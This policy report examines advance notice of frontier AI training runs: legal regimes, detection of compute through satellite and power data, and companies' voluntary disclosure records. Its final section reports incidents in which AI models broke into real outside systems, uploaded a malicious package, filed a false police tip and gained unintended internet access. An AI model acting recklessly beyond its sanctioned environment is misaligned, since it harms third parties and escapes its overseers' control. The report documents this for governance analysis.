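The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets that condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers will usually know this before a large run starts, because they book chips and set a compute budget well ahead. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission accordingly asks them to estimate the total before the main run. Waiting to notify until the run had used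 10²⁵ FLOP would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

The Act comes closest to a pre-launch notification, but it is legally binding, and the notice goes to the Commission rather than to other governments. Its recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which closes some loopholes. The Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. Ansari cites legal research finding that it also applies to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how those duties would apply to a model's day-to-day operation.

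The US executive order of October 2023 required more explicit notice. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, companies had to tell the government about plans to train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, explain how they would reduce the hazards, and disclose the results of tests for dangerous abilities. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, which would have included training planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the episode as proof that compute-based reporting is administratively feasible. That seems too strong, since regular reporting never began and nobody learned how complete the reports would have been.

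Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a notice before each training run. SB 53 adds up the compute of the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. In the worked example, the first summary might not arrive until day 120, the day of release. The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report serious safety incidents.

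The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It asks companies to let the government examine such models for up to 30 days before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version had allowed 90 days. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that officials finished the framework in August but had not published it in September. Without the text, outsiders could not judge whether companies were complying.

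On 29 September the White House presented another order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

Congress is considering stricter rules. A House bill of 25 June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If the final text displaced the Californian and New York reporting duties without replacing them, the country could have less disclosure than it does now.

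The FRONTIER Act would extend the Californian approach to the whole country, with public reports at release and quarterly summaries on internal use. It would cover any developer that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP or "initiated training" of one (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Large developers (those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years) would also have to register, and once that requirement took effect, they could not develop a frontier model without a current registration.

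The registration gives only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the government would know who might be training a frontier model but not what they were training or when. The bill could easily be extended by adding a line for each planned run to the registration, with a duty to update it between the yearly renewals.

None of the regimes reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* has an independent technical way to check whether a developer has reported its compute accurately or disclosed all its relevant runs. Their advantage over the Code is that lying can have legal consequences. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that knowingly published a false statement in a release report could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

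### Proposals for notice before training

Notice of training runs is not an obvious idea even to people who know both AI and arms control. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on how confidence-building measures might apply to AI, with participants from Anthropic, Microsoft and several policy institutes. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, list the results:

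- crisis hotlines
- sharing of information about incidents
- system cards, which describe a model's uses, limits and test results
- labels that identify AI-generated content
- joint testing and crisis exercises
- sharing of safety data and evaluations

The list does not include advance notice of training runs, although the paper's Cold War examples include exchanges of data on troop movements. The paper may also partly explain this omission. Shoker and colleagues observe that AI companies are often willing to share safety research because it's separate from research that improves performance. A training-run notice is about performance, so it would disclose the kind of information that companies and governments prefer to keep private. System cards are easier to accept, but they usually come out with the finished model. Outsiders also struggle to verify them, and Shoker and colleagues warn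 that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do.

In a September 2024 paper, Belfield proposes that companies first be required to notify the government of planned frontier runs before training starts. The American order was still in force then, and his proposal builds on its reporting duty. As the risks grew, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear power plants. Eventually regulators might have to approve certain runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. To encourage cooperation, governments could make access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance.

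Belfield expected the burden to be small because only a few companies could afford frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. That expectation was reasonable for very large initial runs, but it fits repeated post-training less well. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if progress stopped depending on ever more compute, or if developers could spread training over many places.

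The draft treaty on superintelligence would go further by requiring inspectors to approve the runs they oversee in writing before training began. The central body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying behaviour. The draft also has a separate threshold for post-training, which covers models that grow after the main run. But the treaty would create a licensing system in which states ask for permission, whereas a state that announces a missile launch under the Code has already decided to go ahead.

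The difference affects whether companies will volunteer. Belfield's path from notice to approval makes sense for a government that wants more control as the risks increase, but a developer that expects notices to turn into applications for approval has a reason not to start sending them. Governments could promise to use voluntary notices only for preparation and testing, and to seek any power of approval through separate legislation. Companies might doubt that promise, since a later government could break it. A binding duty like the EU's doesn't require their trust, although it still relies on an honest estimate of compute.

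## What outsiders can and cannot see of AI development

Outsiders can easily see frontier AI developers buy chips, build data centres and release models. They see little of what happens in between, when a developer trains a model, refines it and starts using it internally. Rockets, by contrast, are easy to hide in a factory and very hard to hide in flight. A training-run notice would therefore cover one of the least visible stages of AI development, unlike the Code's launch notices, which cover the most visible stage of a missile programme.

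### Chips and money

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so outsiders can estimate how many exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, reports that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the processors, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Belfield points out that even the nuclear supply chain is less concentrated. Each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

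Much of the public data on the AI industry comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. For example, its *Leading AI companies* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips Google uses for its models, at roughly 800,000 in a single quarter.

It is harder to find out who owns the chips and who uses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The owner is often not the user, because some developers rent most of their computing (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used only about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or perhaps slightly more. A large purchase of chips is therefore weak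 evidence of a new frontier model.

Financial information shows which companies can afford to compete. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI also cites reporting by The Information that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models when its total yearly expenses were about $9.7 billion. But these sums cover many experiments and several models, so outsiders cannot tell how much went to each training run.

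### Data centres from above

The chips in a modern AI data centre produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands around the buildings or on their roofs. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts who search satellite images for data centres look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together, these features distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or a factory.

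The cooling equipment also shows roughly how large the site is. From the type of unit and the size and number of its fans, the analysts estimate how much heat it can remove. They then calculate the power available to the computers, called IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow through the towers, listed in a permit document, corresponds to about 212 MW.

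Estimating a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment can go badly wrong. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI therefore compares several kinds of evidence where it can. For each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts (MW), and settled on 147 MW. It calculates that 80 per cent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true figure for a site listed at 500 MW is probably between about 360 and 700 MW.

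In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centres with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. The table shows four of the largest. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
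| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

These four sites have nearly a quarter of the listed power. New Carlisle has the most power but less computing capacity than two smaller sites, because its chips do less work per watt. An outsider who knew a site's power but guessed the wrong chip could misjudge its computing capacity by half.

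The missile comparison holds well for the largest sites, because they are few, costly and visible. New Carlisle would have cost about $39 billion at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so developers keep needing new sites. Even the fastest builders take more than a year to turn bare ground into working computers, and free satellite images show the land being cleared. That gives outsiders far more warning of new capacity than any launch notice gives of a missile test.

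Thermal images can show when the computers start running. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says the heat is often visible days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu sells such images, so it has an interest in the claim, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts does give off a lot of heat.

Outside the best-known American sites, the information is patchier. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Some of the rest is probably spread over many sites below 100 MW, which get less press coverage. Permits are also less useful as a source in countries that do not publish them.

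However, few foreign sites come close to the largest American ones. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Private researchers have also located sites in China. The Washington Times (2025) described a report by Strider, an intelligence company, and the think tank SCSP listing the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centres.

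Trackers don't always agree. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but sells its results to companies. *Data Centers 2026* points out that Epoch AI found New Carlisle would be the first site to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. They disagreed about how fast the site was growing, but neither could have missed it.

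### From the building to the training run

Radar can detect a rocket launch under way, but an analyst who sees a busy data centre cannot tell whether its chips are training a new model, testing ideas for one or answering customers' questions. The same chips can do all three, and may switch between them during the day. The analyst may not know whose work it is either, because the data centre's owner often keeps its rental agreements secret.

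An outsider who wants to estimate the size of a run needs several facts from inside the building:

training compute = chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × share of site used × duration

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s, each rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. An estimate of the compute used in a training run there might assume that this capacity figure is right to within a factor of 1.4 either way, and that the run lasts one to four months, uses between a quarter and all of the site, and achieves 30 to 50 per cent of the chips' top speed. Under these assumptions, the run could use anything from 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a fiftyfold range. Uncertainty about the site's capacity accounts for only a factor of two, and the rest comes from uncertainty about how the developer uses it. The calculation also assumes that a run took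 place.

Such estimates do limit how large a run a site could perform. If a site is too small to finish a run of a given size within a reasonable time, the developer must be using other sites as well or planning a smaller run. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. But the largest sites are so powerful that this limit excludes very little. At 40 per cent of top speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the American reporting threshold, in about 32 hours. A run of that size could begin and end between two satellite photographs without changing what either one shows.

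A developer can spend most of its compute on work other than the final training runs for the models it releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up about 10 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest of such a budget pays for experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data, and unreleased models. An outsider who assigned the whole sum to final runs would have overestimated spending on them about tenfold. A government notified only of final runs would likewise learn about a small part of the research, although those runs produce the models that most people use.

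The pattern of a site's power use distinguishes training from other work. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls at the same rate. Serving customers produces no such regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and need different amounts of work.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could detect large AI training runs. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings if the operator did not try to disguise them. When no large run was under way, it raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so a site with no large run would set off about three false alarms a day unless inspectors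 combined the readings.

The result is encouraging but has yet to be confirmed at a real data centre. The meter also has to be on the site, so a foreign government would need the operator's permission. Detecting training would often be uninformative, because everybody expects a frontier developer to be training something. Officials would still need to know how large the run was and whether it was the one the developer had announced.

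Electricity records can help find computing sites, at least for a government that can obtain them from its own utilities. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) finds that satellites can easily identify a large single data centre and that power-grid data could reveal many that are much smaller. If a developer splits one training run among several sites, even a perfect reading from one building would show only part of the run.

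### After the main run

Post-training is even harder to observe because it usually needs less computing power and developers can spread it over months. Ball expects the problem to grow, since researchers are working on models that keep learning while in use. Such a model would never be finished, so outsiders would have no completion date to identify.

Internal deployment leaves almost no outside trace. For example, suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to process 10 million tokens a day. This is heavy use, but an employee running several AI agents in parallel might reach it. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the company would need 4 × 10²² FLOP a day. A cluster that performs 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second could supply this with about 1 per cent of its time, and no satellite would detect the difference.

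Unlike a launched missile, a trained model remains available for use, and copies of it work as well as the original. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, so someone could copy it or use it outside the country where the developer trained it. One of the main uses of an unreleased model is to automate the company's own research, and *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges frontier companies to publish how far they have done this. Outsiders would otherwise depend on leaks and on whatever the companies chose to mention.

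The public has learned of some models because their developers chose to reveal them after training. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023. It disclosed the August date in a document published with the model. On the day of the release, Microsoft disclosed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for about five weeks, so many people had already used the model without knowing it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release a model with that ability for several months.

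OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. That gap is only a rough upper limit on how long OpenAI's staff could use the trained model before the public could, because the company spent the period testing and changing it. Outsiders would need the date of first internal use to measure the lag properly, and developers seldom give it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that until recently governments had learned of new frontier models only from public announcements or when a company chose to tell them first.

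The release of an AI model, like a missile launch, is hard to overlook. Customers and rivals start testing the model within hours, and if the developer has published the parameters, anyone can count them. Even then, outsiders may not learn how much compute the training took, when it started or how long the company used the model before releasing it.

### Could a large project stay secret?

The argument that outsiders can detect frontier AI projects rests on the projects' size. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre can be before the usual means of detection fail. They cite a test in which a program classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. A 10 MW site holds about 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

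A single site too small for satellites to recognise could hardly train a model above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in time for it to matter, unless its chips were much faster than those in the earlier worked example. At that example's rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, slightly longer than the nine months after which a run stops making economic sense.

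Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about deliberately concealed sites. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. A cluster at the top of that range could exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. They also reason that closer investigation would find much of the world's untraced chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This limits the size of any hidden cluster, but only loosely, since a million chips as fast as the H100 would nearly match the largest data centre in the world. Their figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

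People are another source of evidence. Building a data centre takes researchers, operators, cooling technicians and equipment suppliers, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes interviewing them to find undeclared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, whistleblowers and accidental leaks as further sources. It also notes that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, a load that power grid analysis might reveal.

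Someone is more likely to talk about a project that needs many people, but they may not do so in time. Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected almost eighteen years after the Soviet leadership approved its expansion. Employees of a commercial AI developer would probably talk sooner, but even a one-year delay could be longer than a model stays at the frontier.

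The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its scenario "Plan A" imagines a strict agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. The group gives a covert project less than a 10 per cent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project falls behind mainly because it has only 0.25 per cent of the world's computing power (about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million at the start of 2029).

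This estimate covers both whether the project would stay hidden and whether it would progress fast enough, so it does not mean that outsiders would detect the project nine times out of ten. For example, if the project had a 40 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 20 per cent chance of progressing fast enough, the chance of both would be 8 per cent. In a separate estimate, the group thinks China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute before the agreement took effect without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80 per cent confidence interval assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. One reader objected that China could gain from signing the agreement and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed the United States.

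The estimates depend on chip tracking and inspections that a voluntary notice scheme would not have. Koopmanschap and Barten and the AI Futures Project also ask whether someone could hide a large stock of chips, but a developer that wanted to skip a notice would not need to hide its chips. It could train the model in a publicly known data centre.

Governments evidently have reason to improve their own monitoring of AI development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation. Better intelligence might reveal more unannounced training runs, but an agency may be reluctant to make a public accusation that would expose its source.

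### Where notice would pay

In the earlier model of launch notices, giving notice is worthwhile only if the loss from being caught not giving it exceeds *c* ÷ *p*. The next table applies this to AI, again with invented values.

| Activity | Chance that outsiders learn of it (*p*) | Value of the secret (*c*) | Loss needed for notice to pay (*c* ÷ *p*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building one of the largest data centres | 0.95 | 1 | 1.1 |
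| Releasing a model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Training a model for later release | 0.8 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Training a model for internal use only | 0.1 | 3 | 30 |

A company that builds a very large data centre has little reason to conceal it, so a mild penalty would be enough to get the company to declare it. But if the notice gave only the location and power, other governments would learn little that they could not learn from satellite images and permits. A notice that also gave the type of chip and the companies renting the site would be more useful, but those are the details a company could most easily leave out or misstate.

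A model's release is the event in AI development that most resembles a missile launch. Everyone learns of a release, so anyone who should have received advance notice knows whether it came. Keeping a planned release secret has no value after release day, although a month of secrecy beforehand may still be worth a good deal to a company with close competitors. Whether such a company gives notice then depends on how strongly customers, rivals or a government would object if it didn't. As with a missile launch, outsiders learn that a notice was missing only after the event, when officials have already lost their time to prepare.

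If a developer releases a model, officials can check whether they received notice of the training run that produced it, so they can detect a missing notice, but only after a delay. In the table, *p* is 0.8 rather than 1 because a developer could say the model was only an update of an older one. The delay weakens the incentive to give notice, since a penalty seven months away may matter less to a company than a competitor's next release. A developer could also train a model without giving notice, then send the notice once it had decided to release the model. It would avoid the penalty, and the government would get little of the intended warning.

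If the developer keeps the model for its own use, no release will ever reveal that it failed to give notice. With a detection chance of 0.1, the loss from being caught would have to be ten times the value of the secret to deter concealment. Other governments could also infer little from such a developer's silence. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the chance that a silent, uncaught developer is hiding a run would be 16 per cent.

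## How AI developers have kept voluntary disclosure promises

No leading AI developer appears to have promised to announce its training runs in advance, so nobody can yet directly test the predictions drawn from the missile record. But since 2023, developers have promised to publish safety reports on new models, to say which risks they would refuse to take, and to describe their practices once a year. Researchers have measured how well developers kept some of these promises.

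### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight promises from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies said they would test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the parameters of unreleased models from theft, share information about risks with governments and one another, and publish a report on each significant new model. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

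*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The team searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and two members separately scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent.

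These figures measure only the public evidence that companies kept their promises. Only the promise to report on new models required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept its other promises without publishing evidence and still scored badly. For example, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their models' parameters, but some may have had good security that they preferred not to describe.

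Scores varied widely between indicators. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues put down to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. As with the Code, joining was easier than contributing. All 16 companies belonged to a government consortium that counted as a forum for sharing information, but only seven got credit for a forum that actually shared information about risks.

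The companies did best on their promise to label AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 per cent. Half of them made no models that produce either, so they met those indicators automatically, and their scores resemble the Code's nil forms. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

Companies with more to disclose did better overall. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten. This may be partly because the promises suited the members better, since some of the other companies develop few models of their own.

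### The Seoul promises and Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models.

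The Seoul text lets a company withhold details that would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*), but the company should still give those details to its home government. The Hague Code's exemption for commercial secrets has no similar provision for sharing withheld details with a government. An AI notice scheme could copy the Seoul version.

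*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies yearly, provides a partial check on the promised frameworks. Seven of the 13 developers it covers disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high. Mistral and xAI, which had both signed in Seoul, were not among the seven.

The best-documented lapse is Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Google said the model beat competitors on standard tests "by meaningful margins". The newsletter Transformer soon pointed out the omission and contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta". The promise and the model were both public, so anyone could see that the report was missing.

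Within days Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a different explanation, which TIME later recounted. Doshi said the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, when it launched the finished product.

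Google published its short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, and put off the full technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with detailed test results. The company had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

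The dispute resumed on 29 August, when the activist group PauseAI UK released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promises. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping them and that the UK AI Security Institute was among the model's testers. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

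Google's defence had some basis, because the promises set no deadline for a report and leave open what counts as a release. A company can therefore call a model "experimental" while hundreds of millions of people are able to use it. The Code's launch notices have much the same gaps. Other companies delayed or avoided reports in other ways. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the report 22 days later. In April it published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

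Press criticism may have led Google to publish its report sooner, although the company had already said a report was coming when most of the criticism appeared. Either way, the publicity could not change the fact that British officials received the model only after its public release.

### Yearly reports under the Hiroshima code

The closest match to the Hague Code's annual declaration is company reporting under the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 issued this code in October 2023 and named it after the Hiroshima summit where the work began. Since February 2025, the OECD has collected reports on how companies apply it.

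A company answers 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires companies to report at least once every 12 months. OECD staff confirm that the company is based in an eligible country, answered every question and supplied working links. They do not check whether the answers are true, so their role resembles Austria's under the Code. But the OECD publishes every report in full, and it can remove a company from its list of participants if the company's conduct does not match its report.

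At the end of November 2026, the OECD's website listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026, and 19 others reported for the first time. When the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, more than 50 organisations, named in OECD (2026), pledged to complete it. Six months later, the OECD had published reports from only about 20 of them. The table shows what some of the best-known developers did.

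| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by the end of November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Apparently |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Mistral | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

No Chinese company has reported, but this does not show that any refused. Participating organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or an associated AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions.

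The HAIP reports contain little that an outsider could check. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read the first 24 for *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some large developers, which could have given the most detail, mainly pointed to documents they had already published.

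The problem lies partly in the questions, many of which cover whether a company does something but not how. Stricter questions might deter companies from taking part, though. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies would resist closer comparison if it exposed weaknesses. They also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire completed it.

The Code's annual declarations include a count of launches, but none of the seven sections of the Hiroshima report covers how many models a company trained or how much computing it used. For the comparison with missiles, this is the most important omission. Even a government with excellent intelligence on a company's data centres would find little in the report to compare with that intelligence.

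Bogen and colleagues found that preparing the reports can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps in its procedures. But a foreign government worried about a rival's next model gains little from this.

### What companies disclose about training

The Transparency Index is closer in content to a training-run notice, because some of its 100 indicators concern computing. Companies averaged 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. As in the White House study, two researchers scored each company independently, and this time they agreed on 89 per cent of scores.

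The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates the decline. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and gave no such figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

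Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in their final training runs. Both sell mainly to businesses, and neither was competing to build the largest model. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the main run. Anthropic and OpenAI met none of the nine indicators on computing, and Google met one. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. This would make sense if secrecy about compute is worth more to companies at the frontier.

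A low score does not always mean that the size of a run is secret, however. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two Chinese companies in the index, scored only 26 and 32, but both published their models' parameters and disclosed how much data they had trained them on. With those two numbers, anyone can apply the rule of thumb for training compute. DeepSeek's R1 started from a model with 37 billion active parameters, which the company had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

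6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Outsiders could not make the same calculation for the leading American models of the time, because their developers kept both numbers secret. The Chinese companies were more open on this narrow point than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but they disclosed the figures when they released the models, which was too late to serve as advance notice.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

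Journalists could ask for Gemini's safety report because they could see the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed events that outsiders would have found much harder to discover.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

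On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In July one Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

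In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Satellites could not have detected the pause. Training had already resumed when OpenAI published this account, so the disclosure was closer to a yearly declaration than to a launch notice.

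The companies may have had several reasons to publish. One may have been that someone else might tell the story first. In Anthropic's cases, other people held some of the evidence, because a break-in leaves traces in the victim's records and the police had the false tip. This explanation fits OpenAI's pause less well, although its employees must have known about it and could have talked.

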